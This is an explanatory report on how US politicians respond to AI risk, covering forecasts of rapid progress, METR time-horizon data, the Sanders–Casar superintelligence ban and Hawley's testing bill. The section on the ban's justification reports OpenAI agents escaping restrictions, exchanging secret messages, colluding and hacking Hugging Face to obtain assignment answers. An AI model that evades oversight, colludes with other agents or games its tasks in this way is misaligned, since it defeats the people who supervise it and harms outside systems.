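# Political attention to AI risk and the assumption of continued rapid progress

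## What it means to take AI seriously

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that ordinarily takes human thought, such as writing, programming, mathematics and planning. Politicians of several parties have recently begun to speak publicly about its risks, including lost jobs, misuse, and the possibility that people lose control of the technology altogether. Many commentators hold that taking AI seriously requires expecting it to keep improving fast. Critics answer that this expectation is an ideology, or a sales pitch for the companies that build AI.

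Part of the quarrel comes from the phrase "taking AI seriously", which people use for at least three different beliefs:

- AI already matters, because of what existing systems can do.
- AI's capabilities will keep rising fast.
- AI will surpass humans at nearly everything within a lifetime.

Someone can believe that AI already matters but doubt stronger claims about it. Evidence for one belief is not necessarily evidence for a stronger one. For example, a system that writes good software today shows that AI matters, but not how good its successor will be.

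In this report, a *capability* is something an AI system can do, as shown by tests or use. The *rapid-progress assumption* is the premise that capabilities will keep rising over the next several years about as fast as they have recently, or faster. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Surveys of experts define AGI differently, so two forecasts of it may concern different things. *Superintelligence* (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future.

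### Mowshowitz's three pills

In August 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, sorted people by which of three beliefs about AI they accept in *The Three AI Pills* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In internet slang, to "take a pill" is to face an unwelcome truth. The "AI pilled" know what current systems can do. The "AGI pilled" expect later systems to do a great deal more. The "ASI pilled", who include Mowshowitz, expect AI, within our natural lifetimes, to do approximately everything better than people can. He thinks most people are not yet AI pilled.

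Mowshowitz considers it mistaken but coherent to stop at the AGI pill, and unreasonable to stop before it. He wants people to say when a position depends on that unreasonable view. Part of his argument is that skeptics judge AI by a free chatbot they tried years ago, or by studies of models that newer ones have replaced. He also argues that economists and officials point to a task AI does badly, or to its price, and assume neither will change, even though the cost of a given level of ability has been falling by orders of magnitude.

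Mowshowitz needs a further argument for superintelligence. He suggests imagining one system that combines all the mental abilities found in different humans, has access to all recorded knowledge, and runs as many copies, each faster and cheaper than a human worker. Such a system would outdo everyone even if none of its abilities exceeded the best human's. People who expect AGI but not superintelligence usually believe in bottlenecks. Chips are limited, experiments take time, and extra intelligence may help less and less. Mowshowitz calls this last claim "intelligence denialism", but a reader commenting under his essay puts it better than he does, suggesting that intelligence might be like roundness, which can always increase but makes less and less practical difference.

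The scheme has two gaps. First, Mowshowitz defends the AGI pill mainly by insisting that capabilities "will not permanently stop here", but then describes those who take it as understanding that AI is advancing rapidly. If progress fell to a quarter of its present rate, it would not have stopped, but the rapid-progress assumption would be false. Second, another commenter suggests that AI may become superhuman in formal subjects such as mathematics and coding, where computers can generate and check practice problems without limit, but improve slowly almost everywhere else. No pill covers that view, and the evidence of autumn 2026 gives it some support.

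What hangs on the choice of pill, politically? Less than the tone of the essay suggests. Mowshowitz holds that the AGI pill is enough to justify most measures under serious consideration in August 2026, among them safety testing, audits, transparency rules, liability and the enforcement of export controls. Only the belief in superintelligence soon, together with pessimism about controlling it, leads people to ask for costly steps such as an international pause. (Whether worry about AI risk needs the rapid-progress assumption at all is a further matter.)

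### Yglesias's version for politicians

*Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, an essay by the policy writer Matthew Yglesias published in Slow Boring in May 2025, opens with the possibility that by 2028 concern about AI might overshadow many of the issues that seemed crucial in 2025. Yglesias allows that progress might slow sharply or come to nothing, accelerate into catastrophe, or bring a "normal" economic transformation with large gains and large losses. He argues that the skill of politicians matters most in this last case, because making policy consists largely of dealing with downsides. His example is house fires, which are no longer a great national problem because governments set up fire departments and wrote building codes.

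Yglesias cites US Vice President JD Vance as someone who fails to take AI seriously. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked how people would respond to feeling obsolete, Vance replied that technology tends to make workers more productive, and cited bank tellers, whose numbers grew after the cash machine arrived. Yglesias notes that teller employment peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. Vance also imagined truck drivers sleeping better and concentrating on the last mile of delivery. Yglesias points out that driverless taxis already handle city streets, and that the economic promise of self-driving trucks comes from not paying drivers.

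The most substantive part of the essay is about taxes. Payroll taxes finance Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programs for older people. If AI makes the country richer while wages shrink as a share of the economy, both programs will run out of money sooner, even though the country will be better able than ever to afford them. Yglesias calls this a dumb, avoidable problem, though avoiding it still requires action.

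Yglesias asks politicians to treat rapid progress as a real possibility and plan for it, while Mowshowitz asks people to believe in it. Yglesias's weaker demand is much easier to defend, but it also commits a politician to less. He partly admits this, since the remedies he proposes, such as taxing pollution and road congestion, are ones he already favored ten or fifteen years earlier.

### How fast capabilities are rising

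The best-known measure of how fast AI is progressing is the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at every task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

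The figure for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This refers to how long tasks take a person. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, so the figure does not mean GPT-5 could work alone for two hours. GPT-5 also did not have an even chance at every two-hour task. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

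METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, or every 131 days counting only models since 2023. Starting from 2 hours 17 minutes, a year of growth would bring it to a little over 8 hours at the slower pace and nearly 16 at the faster one. The seemingly technical choice of doubling time therefore determines whether one expects next year's AI to be able to do one day's work or two.

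METR's estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, with a plausible range from 117 to 480. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

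A steady doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete does not mean a steady gain in difficulty. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By METR's estimates, the best models crossed that easier range between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and early 2025. Progress in those years was probably fast partly for this reason, but that doesn't explain the growth since then. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, so "exponential" and "hitting a wall" describe the measure and only loosely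 the ability behind it. Anyone who asserts or denies rapid progress should therefore say which measure they mean.

By the measures available in autumn 2026, AI capabilities are high and rising fast, but unevenly. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. Models without that feature gained about 6 points a year. On November 9 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and above the trend, though Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that this is a single data point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that METR researchers published on November 20, uses much longer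 tasks. The best models can now finish work that takes a person about a week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) relays in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The models' judgment lags behind. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its researchers found none of the designs useful, although the newest models were "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier were clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's offices, and none met the standard for an employee.

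### Telling a scientific position from an ideological one

The charge of ideology concerns how people hold a belief, so the belief may be true even if the charge is fair. We can examine the charge by asking what observation would refute the belief, whether the evidence for it is independent of the interests of those who hold it, and whether they revise it when their forecasts fail.

Mowshowitz names observations that would shift his view, at least on superintelligence. He would give more weight to the AGI-only view after a sustained period of clearly diminishing returns, especially if last year's model no longer felt so far behind. This test is loose because he does not say how long the period must last, and a feeling of being behind is hard to check. The timeline "within our natural lifetimes" is even harder to test, since events can make it look less likely but cannot refute it for decades.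 The rapid-progress assumption is easier to test because it covers only several years and can be given a number. If METR's doubling time stretched from four months to eighteen and stayed there, the assumption would have failed on that measure.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that there is already evidence against the assumption of continued rapid progress. He compares the task lengths that OpenAI and Google recorded in their own daily work with those inferred from benchmarks, both at an 80% success rate. The inferred figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. This gap alone would not refute a claim about growth, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's in-house figure rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. Four months at one company is a short record, and his benchmark figures are extrapolated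 from Epoch AI's index, a weakness he discusses. Still, this is the right kind of test. If task lengths in real work stay flat for another year or two while those inferred from benchmarks keep doubling, the assumption will hold only for benchmarks.

The record on independence is mixed. AI companies raise money on the expectation of progress, and by Mowshowitz's account the leading labs and a large share of their staff hold the strongest of the three beliefs. The labs also set the terms on which much of the evidence about their internal work becomes public. METR recently examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in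 October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that the material could help other developers, may well be sound, but readers have to take the conclusion largely on METR's word.

Outsiders can check the public tests, as Fithian and ErnestScribbler did by reworking METR's time-horizon data. Companies also sometimes publish figures that do not flatter them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Two months later, OpenAI's follow-up, *The jagged frontier* (2026), described where its agents remain weak. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and fail 75% of complex coding tasks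 on inference (running trained models). Figures like these deserve more trust than the announcement, but not complete trust, because a company that fears regulation has some reason to look far from full automation.

Some forecasters revise their predictions in public, and in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress had instead been only somewhat faster than the historical rate, he wrote. His forecast for 2026 was too low. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by 15 to 30% that year, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic was far higher. After reading that estimate, Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly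 toward an earlier date for the full automation of AI research, but only moderately toward the view that an explosive acceleration would follow. Mowshowitz barely changed his view, explaining that he had already made his large revisions. That may be true, but someone whom no result could surprise would write the same thing, and readers can tell the two apart only if forecasts have dates and numbers.

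The opposite premise, that AI will stay roughly as it is, is also a forecast and should be judged by the same questions. People seldom state it, but they plan as if it were true. Yglesias complains that most Washington think tanks are still rehashing agendas from Barack Obama's second term. Epoch AI's best score rose from about 126 in March 2023 to about 137 in September 2024 and about 174 in November 2026, so anyone who expected a standstill at either of the earlier dates was wrong. People can also have an interest in holding the premise. A profession may prefer not to think about being replaced, and a government may have no plan and no money for one. People who respond to each new capability by choosing a harder test, without changing their expectations, are failing to revise their forecast, as are those who predict superintelligence and keep moving the date. These objections don't apply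 to critics such as Naam, who calls present systems impressive but disputes how fast they are improving.

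## US Democrats and Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, wants Congress to outlaw superintelligence. Axios called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Sanders has campaigned against the power of billionaires for decades, and most of his complaints about AI are part of that campaign. He objects to lost jobs, higher electricity bills, and a few rich men making decisions for everyone. Those complaints would largely still apply if AI progress slowed. The case for the ban does depend on a forecast, but more on what AI could eventually do than on how soon it could do it.

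### From jobs to a ban

In a 2025 interview with the technology site Gizmodo, Sanders talked mainly about unemployment and inequality. He tended to agree with people who expect massive job losses, and thought AI's effects could be much more severe than the Industrial Revolution's. He was more guarded about people losing control of AI. He said the idea was "not science fiction", but attributed it to knowledgeable people in the industry and did not say how likely he thought it was.

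In February 2026, Sanders told the Senate that the world was at the start of its most profound technological revolution (Congressional Record, 2026). A month later he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) and launched it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, another leading progressive. At the launch, he said he feared that Congress was "totally unprepared" for changes already under way (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*).

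The bill would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models, until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions. Under those laws, the government would review AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise anyone's electricity bill, worsen climate change or take subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could veto them. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, which for now would probably mean almost every country.

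The bill relies heavily on forecasts by businessmen to justify its measures. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicts that AI will fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, a forecast that will be easy to check in 2027. Jim Farley of Ford expects half of American white-collar jobs to disappear within a decade. The bill also quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. Sanders rarely trusts technology executives on other subjects, and several of those he quotes sell AI, so their predictions are weak support.

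Most of the conditions don't depend on the forecasts. A data center draws electricity whether or not its models improve, and if progress stalled, a town would have even less reason to accept one. Reviewing products before release makes sense if today's products can do harm. It is less clear whether the demand on jobs depends on the forecasts. AI that already writes good software can displace some workers, but the losses in the tens of millions that Sanders often mentions would require systems that can do far more.

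After introducing the bill, Sanders wrote a Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, in which he asks six times how the country can "rush forward" with AI. He begins with jobs, then covers chatbot friendships among teenagers, surveillance, faked videos of politicians, and electricity and water before turning to human extinction. Four of the six questions concern things that have already begun. He also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 65% opposed new data centers in their community. He may have ordered the topics as much by what voters care about as by what worries him most.

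Extinction became the main concern in late April 2026, when Sanders held a discussion at the Capitol with Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and two Chinese experts who joined remotely, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The newsletter Pekingnology published a transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders opened with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the AI revolution will be ten times bigger and ten times faster than the industrial revolution. Sanders concluded that it could have 100 times the impact. The arithmetic is doubtful, since a change ten times as large in a tenth of the time is 100 times as abrupt but still only ten times as large. Later he asked whether anybody had any idea how AI would work in 10 or 20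 years. This uncertainty is a better argument for caution, because it doesn't depend on knowing how AI will develop.

Zeng gave Sanders a reason to worry that has little to do with rapid progress. He agreed that nobody has a practical way to keep a superintelligence safe, but said people could cause a catastrophe without superintelligence, by misunderstanding today's AI and letting it make decisions, for example about nuclear weapons. In his view, today's AI processes information without real understanding. Xue's main complaint, that technology changes much faster than the rules for it, does depend on the pace of progress. Xue also rejected the idea that the US and China are in an AI race, and proposed that they work together on safety standards.

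The event annoyed people in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. He was disputing who should be in charge of AI, not how far it will go. In the *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, released on May 11, Sanders went on to ask Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to work toward a treaty banning superintelligence.

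Sanders also continued to address the economic side. In June he introduced a bill to create a public investment fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Sanders can argue for sharing the wealth without forecasting AI progress. But the stock's price depends on investors' forecasts, so the fund would shrink if AI fell short of their expectations.

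### What the bill would ban, pause and create

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause work on advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The definition of superintelligence changed between May and September. In May, Sanders called it an artificial mind "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued in early September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only matched people would normally count as AGI, so this wording would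 have banned AGI too. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill itself as covering systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks. Both September versions also cover any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of its other abilities.

These differences could make the ban apply years earlier or later. In autumn 2026, AI outperformed nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but the best models fell short of an employee's standard on real tasks from Epoch AI's offices. Whether such a system beats people in "most" domains depends on how domains are counted, which a court might have to decide.

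The widest part of the ban covers systems with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical essay in a libertarian magazine, the bill lists six of these traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and changing one's own functions.

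Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use, because the sponsors themselves say in their press release that today's models hack and automate research. This objection is hard to answer on the wording that Reason quotes. Although the sponsors promote the bill as a ban on a machine that does not exist yet, existing models have several of the forbidden traits, so the precursor clause barely depends on future progress.

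The pause would apply to systems whose training takes 10<sup>25</sup> or more computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, above that threshold, so the pause would also cover systems trained with much less computing than the leading ones of 2026. It would begin immediately and end when the new department had a full staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

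The department would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities, supervise the removal of those capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on international agreements. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

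The bill's sponsors argue largely from events that had already happened. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. According to Axios, the agents had hacked the AI firm Hugging Face to find the answers to an assignment. Sanders's office also recalls that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology got ahead of their safeguards. This is a good argument for supervising the companies and holding them to their word, and it doesn't depend on a forecast. But breaking into a software firm is far less serious than ending humanity, and Sanders's warning about the latter depends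 on the assumption that later systems will be much more capable.

Sanders's case for the ban doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. A ban makes sense to anyone who thinks people could build a superintelligence but not control it, whether it is five years away or fifty. If nobody can build one, the ban does little harm. The pause, however, would have drawbacks from its first day, so the case for it depends heavily on how fast AI is advancing. If capabilities were rising slowly, Congress could set up the department and write the rules while development went on.

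Mowshowitz would expect someone who calls for a pause to think superintelligence is near. Sanders instead argues that the companies' leaders admit they are already losing control, so it is irresponsible to let them build something more advanced.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants Congress to confront the risks of superintelligence, gave the sponsors credit but asked for a more measured approach. Other critics, including some left-wing intellectuals, regard talk of doom as another form of industry advertising.

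Many Democrats prefer milder measures, often proposed with a Republican. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill for voluntary standards on AI agents, as Common Dreams reported. Other bipartisan bills would have the government test advanced systems (Richard Blumenthal with Josh Hawley), require a "kill switch" (Ted Lieu with Nathaniel Moran), or require independent audits (Lori Trahan with Jay Obernolte). According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, these auditors would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophe are adequate, but the company could apparently ignore their advice. Such tests and audits are useful at any speed of progress, though they would need to be repeated more often if progress is faster.

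### Coxon's warning

On September 8, five days after Sanders's announcement, a researcher named Jacob Coxon drew far more attention. Coxon had quit Anthropic after four months, giving up his equity, and wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that several current employees publicly backed him, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

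Coxon's post is mainly a claim about what AI developers believe. His former colleagues' posts support it, though they come from only a handful of employees. Whether the developers are right is a separate question. Their fear depends on the assumption of rapid progress more than anything in Sanders's bill does, because it gives AI only about four years to become that dangerous. It is also hard to test, because reaching 2030 without a disaster won't refute the claim that one *could* have happened. Many people will still remember the warning as a failed prediction.

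Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, such as Johnny Olszewski of Maryland, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. On September 13, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Then 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026). Signing carried little risk for them, since Republicans controlled the agenda and the election was seven weeks away. Many Democrats were already describing AI as something to address in 2027.

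Greg Landsman of Ohio told Solender that regulating AI was "so straightforward" compared with reducing the national debt, because everyone wants rules, including the industry. But people who want rules can still disagree about nearly all of them, and the Democrats' own proposals already ranged from the voluntary standards in Gottheimer's to the prison terms in Sanders's.

The proposal with the broadest support was a select committee, a special panel that Congress sets up for a single subject. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona called for a bipartisan one on AI, and Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. Jeffries had not decided whether to pursue it if Democrats won the House. Some members disliked the idea because the panel might intrude on existing committees' jurisdiction, but most of Solender's sources thought it had a decent chance. Members could support it with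 hardly any view about the future, as long as they thought that AI is complicated and that Congress understands it poorly.

One supporter, the top Democrat on one of the committees, thought Coxon was wrong. The lawmaker told Solender anonymously that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility, and wanted a select committee because it would be "a waste" for staff to learn about AI in depth when a special panel could do it for them.

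This is an understandable rule of thumb, since members of Congress hear many predictions of disaster and cannot check them all. But how extreme a prediction sounds is weak evidence of whether it is true, and the lawmaker gave Solender no argument against this one. Leaving AI to specialists also assumes that committees on defense, banking or health can manage for the next few years without knowing much about it. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction entirely could still doubt that. People who warn about AI may rouse dozens of members of Congress by giving a short deadline, but the remark suggests that this can also put off someone who would have backed a modest step anyway.

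### After the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3 and take control on January 3, 2027. The day after METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. In an interview released on November 11, he called for a narrower "skinny bill" on RSI alone, which he thought might win some Republican votes.

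The ban depends more on the rapid-progress assumption than the Democrats' other proposals do. According to Reason, METR attributed most of that acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that effect faded, or was limited by chip shortages and slow experiments, self-improvement would be much less dangerous and a ban much less urgent. The ban is also hard to write. When asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs, so a law would have to distinguish help with programming from self-improvement.

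Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce theirs again in January. Trump, who has resisted calls for more AI oversight, could veto it. The sponsors are therefore also looking to the 2028 presidential election. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Two possible candidates had already acted on AI by other means in September. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate it, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

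Jeffries, whom House Democrats nominated for speaker by 251 votes to 11, may prefer hearings to a bill. *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that after Coxon's warning, an AI program built by one of his staff recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". The program also suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing Coxon, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats. His office said he did not know about the program and never used its material.

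Still, Jeffries has since promised a wide-ranging investigation. On November 23, after the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, he said Congress would look into wrongdoing at the company and abuse of power at the Commerce Department. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of such plans, with headings that include data centers, surveillance, and ties between the White House and the industry. Most of these inquiries would be equally justified if AI stopped improving.

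## US Republicans between testing bills and Trump's charge of a hoax

Republicans hold the White House and, until January 3, 2027, both chambers of Congress, so no AI bill could become law in 2026 without Republican votes. Some Republicans want compulsory federal testing of advanced AI, while President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Expectations about progress do not explain the split, since Trump predicts enormous economic gains from AI and some of the Republicans who want rules base their case mainly on what AI has already done.

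### Hawley's testing bill

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has gone further than most of his party. On September 29, 2025, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill is meant to give Congress test results on which to base later rules. Its opening section describes AI as advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", which is close to the assumption that rapid progress will continue, but the tests don't depend on that assumption.

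The bill applies to anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but only Congress could put it into effect. If better algorithms made smaller systems just as dangerous, an outdated threshold might stay in force for years.

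These developers would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A developer that refused could not release its system, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no penalty for bad results, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly on every test.

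"Release" here means giving outsiders access. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own testing environment, so the ban on release would not have stopped them. The duty to take part in the program might have let the government see the model earlier, since that duty begins when a developer takes steps to start training.

The department would have 90 days to set up the program. Its testers would attack each system's safeguards with the skill of sophisticated criminals or spies, and collect data on how likely the system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and deception of the people in charge. It also covers a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Read literally, loss of control includes ordinary bugs, because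 it covers any behavior contrary to a system's instructions. Tests of one model can also reveal little about its effect on labor markets, which depends on how thousands of employers use it.

A few clauses deal with superintelligence. The department would help Congress judge whether AI could reach it and prepare options for preventing or managing it, including nationalization. A system would count as superintelligence only if it could work alone for long periods toward broad goals, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that evade human control. The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, would ban systems with any one of six traits.

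Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing and on monitoring AI hardware. It would update the plan at least once a year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of the tasks AI can finish would grow about tenfold before the first plan was due. Growth that fast is a reason to start early, but also a reason to doubt that annual updates would be frequent enough.

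Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objects that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is already a form of regulation and would certainly grow into more. Calling it regulation is fair, but that counts against the bill only if regulation is a bad idea. The blog also points out a more practical problem, that the bill provides no new money. Testing of this kind requires scarce specialists and a lot of computing.

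By September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal could cite actual incidents to support their case. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they wrote to congressional leaders that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI could do to computer systems. Hawley has at least one Republican ally on testing, Sen. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. A draft bill from her office has sections with the same headings as his bill, on the duty to participate, the penalties and the evaluation program.

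Hawley also wants to hold companies liable. At a hearing he chaired on September 30, he argued that an AI agent is a product and that a company that recklessly makes one should be liable if the agent crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he was preparing a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written with human criminals in mind. He recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody proves the developer was careless.

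Liability suits people who are unsure how fast AI will progress, because companies pay only for harm that happens and Congress doesn't have to predict that harm. It doesn't help against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

### Bannon and the populists

Some of the strongest opposition to AI on the right comes from outside Congress. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, calls AI one of the "most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind". Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* describes him as particularly influential in making existential risk a concern among Trump's supporters. His position is closer to Bernie Sanders's than to Trump's. In October 2025 he and many AI scientists signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely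 and strong public support.

In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, explains how a conservative can arrive at such views. He fears that a handful of technology companies will shape what people know and how they vote, automation will destroy jobs faster than society can adapt, and people will lose their privacy and liberty. The first fear would be reasonable even if AI never improved again, because it is about who owns the technology. Kendal is much less sure what to do. He believes in limited government and is reluctant to ask for new regulations, so he asks for AI systems with built-in protections for free speech, due process and privacy, but he does not explain who would make companies build them.

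### Rules meant to let AI flourish

Representatives Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Jay Obernolte of California are not hostile to the industry. Solender reported that after Jacob Coxon's warning, Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking to reduce the risks. On July 23, 2026, both men introduced bills they had written with Democrats. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that OpenAI had disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident days earlier.

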